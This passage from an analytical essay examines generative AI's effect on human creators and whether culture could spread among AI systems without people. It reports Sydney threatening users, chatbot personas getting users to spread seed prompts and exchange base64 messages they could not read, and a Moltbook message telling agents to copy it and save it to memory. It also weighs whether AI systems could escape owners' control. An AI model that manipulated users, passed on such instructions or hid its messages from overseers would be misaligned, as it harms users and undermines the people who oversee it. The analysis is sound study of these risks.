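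Artists who work for fans rather than businesses reacted similarly. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who did not take up AI as a main tool posted significantly less, and their pictures attracted fewer bookmarks. Those who drew characters from series that AI users favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back most. Comic artists were less affected because comics need a consistent style across panels. The illustrators most exposed to AI began to avoid the tags used on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of series.

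This is good evidence of displacement but weaker evidence about earnings, because the studies measured uploads, bookmarks and sales, and artists may have other income. The WGA reports fewer jobs in Hollywood but attributes the decline to a contraction of the industry, not to AI.

### Who benefits from cheaper works

High costs kept out good works along with bad ones. The marketplace gained active artists overall, and many of them presumably could not have afforded models, travel and equipment. Goldberg and Lam found that output grew by about 160 percent in small markets, where buyers previously had few choices, and by about 85 percent in large ones. Generators also make it easier to take part in culture for people like Telisha Jones, the poet behind Xania Monet, who can release R&B songs without being a singer or hiring a band.

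Cheaper production also helps propagandists, because someone who could once afford ten versions of a message can now write one for every town. But making more versions improves the best one only slowly, and human labour was already cheap enough for people in India and Pakistan to run anonymous political accounts for small sums. The marketplace study shows that high costs had limited the number of works, but it can't show whether they had also limited harm.

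### Experience as something generators need

Nobody has measured how much creators' experience of life restrained the firms they worked for. Adorno gives a philosophical reason to value that experience. According to Morgan, he doubted that people could know the whole world through instrumental reason, which looks for the best means to a given end, and he hoped art could let them imagine a different society. Audience data suit instrumental reason because they record how people respond to what is already on offer. But Adorno thought commercial culture had shut out this kind of experience even when people wrote all the songs, so his work gives little support to the claim that songwriters preserved it.

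Economic models suggest a more practical reason, which is that generators learn from people. In Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, creators compete with a generator for attention, and each creator's share is

x / (s + a × sᵇ)

- x is how much the creator makes, adjusted for quality.
- s is the total that all human creators make.
- a × sᵇ is what the generator makes, where a and b describe how well it learns from human work.

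Suppose human creators make 100 units in total, and one of them makes 5. Without a generator, she gets 5 percent of the attention. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the generator makes 10 units and her share falls to about 4.5 percent. If a is 10 with the same b, the generator makes 100 units and she gets 2.5 percent.

In this model, creators respond to the competition by making less, but they never disappear. But if anyone can use the generator for free, the least efficient creators switch to it first, and in a crowded market nearly everyone may switch, leaving only a few of the best working by hand. This roughly matches the stock image marketplace, where Goldberg and Lam concluded that the artists who left were mostly the weaker ones.

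The survival of human creators depends heavily on the formula's assumption that if people make nothing, the generator makes nothing. A real generator would still have what it learned from old songs, so it could keep producing for years after the last songwriter gave up, though its songs would become dated.

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model what happens as a generator becomes outdated. Users choose between a chatbot and a human forum where they answer one another's questions. The chatbot gets less useful the longer its owner goes without retraining it, and the forum gets less useful as people leave. In one example, the chatbot starts out three times as useful as a busy forum. If the owner never retrains it, users are ahead in total for six rounds and behind from then on. They can't simply go back, because a forum with few users is little help to anyone.

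In that example, an owner maximizing revenue would retrain the chatbot often enough to leave users better off. But Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable retraining schedule leaves users worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. (The paper's title refers to a road network in which adding a road slows traffic.) The loss is easy to see in programming because answers go out of date. People might take longer to notice if nobody was writing new songs about how they live now.

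Paying creators would only partly solve this. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform that pays for sufficiently valuable works. In this model, once everyone has access to a generator, no creator strictly prefers working by hand, and no such payment scheme fully prevents the generator from distorting the mix of works unless the generator has been trained perfectly. Sahoo proposes requiring AI systems in creative fields to keep human creators economically viable through compulsory licensing payments. That would protect incomes, but songwriters living on royalties from training data would have no commissions to refuse, so they could not restrain what gets made by turning down work.

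### Which restraints are documented

Collective bargaining and cost have the best evidence as restraints. Writers won terms that studios had endured a long strike to resist, and those terms survived the next negotiation. When the cost of making an image fell, the number of images more than doubled. But the bargaining protected jobs more than audiences, and cost had limited all works regardless of merit. The evidence for professional norms includes cases of individual resistance, such as the editors at Spotify, but no comparison of people and machines under the same incentives. The claim that creators' experience is valuable rests on argument and on models that partly assume it.

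Even the documented restraints depended on firms needing human creators. Generators can remove that need, which no change to a ranking rule could do.

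## Can culture spread without human hosts?

A studio that replaces its screenwriters with AI still needs human viewers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that culture might one day not need a human audience, because AI systems could keep a belief going even while it harmed people.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Jan Kulveit develops the idea in a 2026 essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, which retells a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By Kulveit's account, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. The survivors had to ask the colonists for help.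 As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it destroyed the community that held it.

Readers of the essay pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. The prophecy lost its believers even though many of them lived. A simpler explanation for its end is that people saw it fail when the ancestors never came. If AI systems carried a belief, the deaths of believers would no longer stop it. But people's disappointment still could, unless the systems kept spreading the belief after people had seen what it did.

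### The limit on harm

A germ that kills too quickly gets few chances to spread. Kulveit contrasts COVID, which left most of its hosts alive to infect others, with Ebola, which spreads poorly because it kills so many of its hosts so fast. Something similar applies to beliefs. The number of new believers each believer makes is roughly the number they persuade in a year times the years they remain able to persuade anyone. If believers persuade two people a year but starve after four months, each makes about 0.67 new believers, and the belief dies out. Believers in something milder might persuade only one person every two years but stay healthy for ten, so each would make five.

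The limit therefore applies only to harm that reaches believers before they pass the belief on. It has never protected anyone else, and Kulveit notes that the worst ideologies to survive tend to harm other groups. If AI systems became the main carriers, the limit would depend on how long each system stayed in service, and all humans would be as unprotected as those other groups. Kulveit compares this to a virus that spreads mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another. Natural selection does nothing to make the virus milder in the second species.

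Being able to spread without human hosts would remove a limit on how much ideas can harm people, but it would not push them towards harm. One commenter asked why such ideas would become harmful to people rather than neutral. Another observed that most of the world's ideas do not need the Xhosa to spread, so by Kulveit's logic they should have evolved to be as bad for the Xhosa as possible.

Indifference can still do damage by accident. In May 2024 Google's AI advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce, advice it had taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Cooks would hardly have passed that recipe on to one another. Even so, one person wrote the joke and another kept it in circulation.

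Another commenter asked whether the argument already applies to social media, where a platform can spread an idea whether or not its believers are sane or powerful. If it does, recommenders began to loosen the limit years ago, and the results have been bad but survivable. The commenter thought mild versions of the danger were likely, and put the chance of a catastrophic version at perhaps 10 percent if people have AI advisers that do what their users intend. But people still have to believe what a recommender spreads and act on it, so recommenders loosen the limit much less than AI carriers would.

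Kulveit does not expect a repeat of the cattle-killing. He thinks it more likely that some ideas, such as the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors, will persuade people to spend their resources spreading those ideas through AI. People would then remain useful as hosts, at least while they had resources to give. One commenter thought this would require superhuman powers of persuasion. Kulveit replied that the philosopher Will MacAskill has no such powers, yet helped build a set of ideas that led many people to give up money and change careers.

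### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a persona called Sydney during long conversations. Sydney declared love for users, threatened them and became defensive about its identity. Users posted the conversations and newspapers reported them, so text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a model from another company, Llama 3.1 405B, easily behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

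Sahoo describes Sydney as a strain "propagated not by humans but by the AI training loop itself". But he also reports that users sought out the character and news coverage spread it. Companies also paid for the computing and decided what to train on, and somebody typed the lines that brought Sydney back. A model can also imitate Hamlet on request, because people have written so much about him. Sydney would be a better example of culture spreading without human hosts if it kept appearing in conversations where nobody asked for it, even after companies tried to remove it.

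### Personas that users passed on

In 2025 some chatbot users began doing a lot of work on behalf of a chatbot's character. Adele Lopez documented this in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) after looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. Typically, a user of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model reported that the AI had "awakened" and then posted its manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Eventually the chatbot was writing nearly everything on the account.

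Many users also posted what Lopez calls seeds, which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made spores, files with enough information to recreate a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

People carried out nearly every step. They copied the text, opened the accounts, founded the forums and supplied the audience, while OpenAI ran the model. In one case, two personas exchanged messages in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols, so their users probably could not read what they were passing on. Those users were still hosts, because the conversation would have ended if either had stopped pasting.

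Some of the personas may not have spread at all. Users were upset to find that other people had the same "insights", so Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. If so, a production bias in GPT-4o could explain much of the resemblance without any copying between users. The timing fits this explanation, since the surge followed an update to GPT-4o in late March and activity cooled after OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August. But some seeds did work, so copying could have added to the effect.

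Lopez collected her cases by hand from public posts, so they cannot show how common the pattern was, and she judged the harm from outside. One commenter doubted that "parasitic" was the right word, because users who believed a chatbot was a mind in distress may have acted out of misguided kindness. The commenter added that nobody could explain Christianity by describing only how the Bible gets copied, and not what Christians believe. Lopez answered that a parasite can have a willing host.

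In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, used the parasite analogy to make predictions. A persona that depends on a long private relationship should become fairly mild, because it needs a user who keeps coming back. One that spreads through training data can do more harm, since the user only has to upload a manifesto once. If AI systems pass a pattern directly to one another, nothing selects against harming people. Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, and wrote that personas still looking much alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Repeating Lopez's search now would test this prediction.

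### Moltbook

Moltbook was a more promising place to look for culture without human hosts, because AI agents wrote its posts and comments and cast its votes. It opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site. Most of the agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which prompts an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days the site had manifestos against humanity, claims of a secret language and a religion called Crustafarianism, based on lobsters and moulting.

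Much of this was less independent than it looked. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. A researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

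Li used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.18, which suggests it was posting on a schedule. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but score 1.3, which suggests a person was intervening. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which he counts as human-influenced. He also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. One of these themes, agents writing about "my human", came from the site's own instructions to agents.

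The regularity of an agent's posts is only a rough guide to whether a human is directing it. An agent can post irregularly because its computer crashed, and one that posts at regular intervals may be following its owner's instructions. Li uses a 44-hour shutdown of the site as a check, but his paper is inconsistent about which agents returned first. He also treats the absurd humour of the first Crustafarian post as a sign of a human author, though a language model could have written it.

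Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that comments on Moltbook appeared too quickly and in too great a number for people to have written them all. But owners still set up the agents and told them how to behave. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour on Moltbook depended mainly on the file that describes its personality, rather than on other agents' responses. Some agents could edit that file themselves, which would let them change without their owners' involvement.

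A culture can exist among agents only if they influence one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found very little such influence. Agents hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with, no lasting leaders emerged, and the site's agents had no shared memory of who or what mattered. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, studied about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. Such patterns can arise without shared beliefs, so the two findings are compatible.

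*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes something close to a direct test. A message on Moltbook contained an invitation for agents to write about daily life with their humans in one forum, with instructions to copy the whole invitation into every future post and save this rule in their memory. A few agents obeyed, but seven automated accounts wrote most of the posts. When those seven stopped, the forum soon went quiet, and there was no evidence that any agent that picked up the message passed it on.

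Moltbook could still affect later models through their training data. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 232,000 Moltbook posts and tested it on questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score fell from 36.6 to 18.7 percent. Training on the same amount of Reddit data lowered the score to 21.4 percent, so little of the drop came from the posts being written by machines. Moltbook can affect later models this way only if a developer decides to train on its posts.

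### Conventions among language models

Language models' influence on one another is clearer in the laboratory than it was on Moltbook. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025) describes groups of models that settle on shared conventions. A convention is a choice that works because others make it too, such as driving on the left. No person has to carry it from one model to the next, so these experiments are the best of the four examples of culture passing directly between machines. But researchers set the task, start the models and decide when to stop. They also have no reason to intervene when a convention harms nobody, so the experiments cannot show what would happen if people wanted to get rid of one.

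People supplied most of what each of these cultures needed:

| Case | Prompts | Computing power | Publicity | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Chatbot users | Microsoft, then other developers | Users and newspapers | People |
| Personas of 2025 | Users, often with text their chatbots wrote | Mostly OpenAI | Users on Reddit and elsewhere | People and other users' chatbots |
| Moltbook | Agents' owners and the site | Owners and AI companies | News and social media | Agents, with people watching |
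| Conventions | Researchers | Researchers and AI companies | Researchers | Other models |

### Who can switch it off

The companies that own AI systems can retrain them or turn them off. Microsoft suppressed Sydney, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Moltbook went offline for almost two days after its security failed, and in March 2026 Meta agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Even if ideas passed only between machines, people would still choose which machines to keep, so an idea that led AI systems to harm their owners would be unlikely to last.

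Competition could weaken that control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to those that do not. Suppose agents negotiating orders for a thousand firms develop shared habits that no person fully understands. A firm that made its own agents drop those habits might get slower deliveries and worse prices. Each owner could switch the culture off, but only by leaving the market. Customers can also limit an owner's choices. When users campaigned for the return of GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it within days. Models that anyone can download are even harder to recall.

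But those pressures come largely from people. Users wanted GPT-4o back, and firms compete for customers who have money to spend. If a culture among machines left those customers destitute, the firms running the machines would lose their income. That limit would disappear only if AI systems also did most of the earning and spending, which Kulveit and colleagues forecast in their argument about the economy. Their prediction about culture therefore depends on their prediction about the economy.

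One commenter on Kulveit's essay expects AI systems to keep their original values, since they can prevent changes to them more easily than people can. If so, a harmful culture might never evolve among AI systems.

### What independence would look like

Researchers could test for independence on a small scale by giving a harmless message to some agents and counting how many others pick it up from them. They would also check how often agents that never saw the message write something similar, in case the model tends to do so anyway. If 100 agents pass it to 60 others, who pass it to 36, and so on at the same rate, it will reach about 250 agents in all and then disappear. If each agent passes it to an average of 1.1 new ones, it will keep spreading until it runs out of new agents. To count as independent, the message would have to spread after the researchers and their original agents had left,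 without owners prompting it or newspapers reporting it.

That would show that agents can act as hosts, but not that human welfare no longer limits what spreads. Researchers would also need to compare two versions of the message, one that costs the agents' owners nothing and one that wastes their money. If owners noticed the costly version and deleted it, human selection would still be working. The limit would be gone if the costly version spread just as well as the other for months and across generations of models, despite the owners' efforts to stop it.
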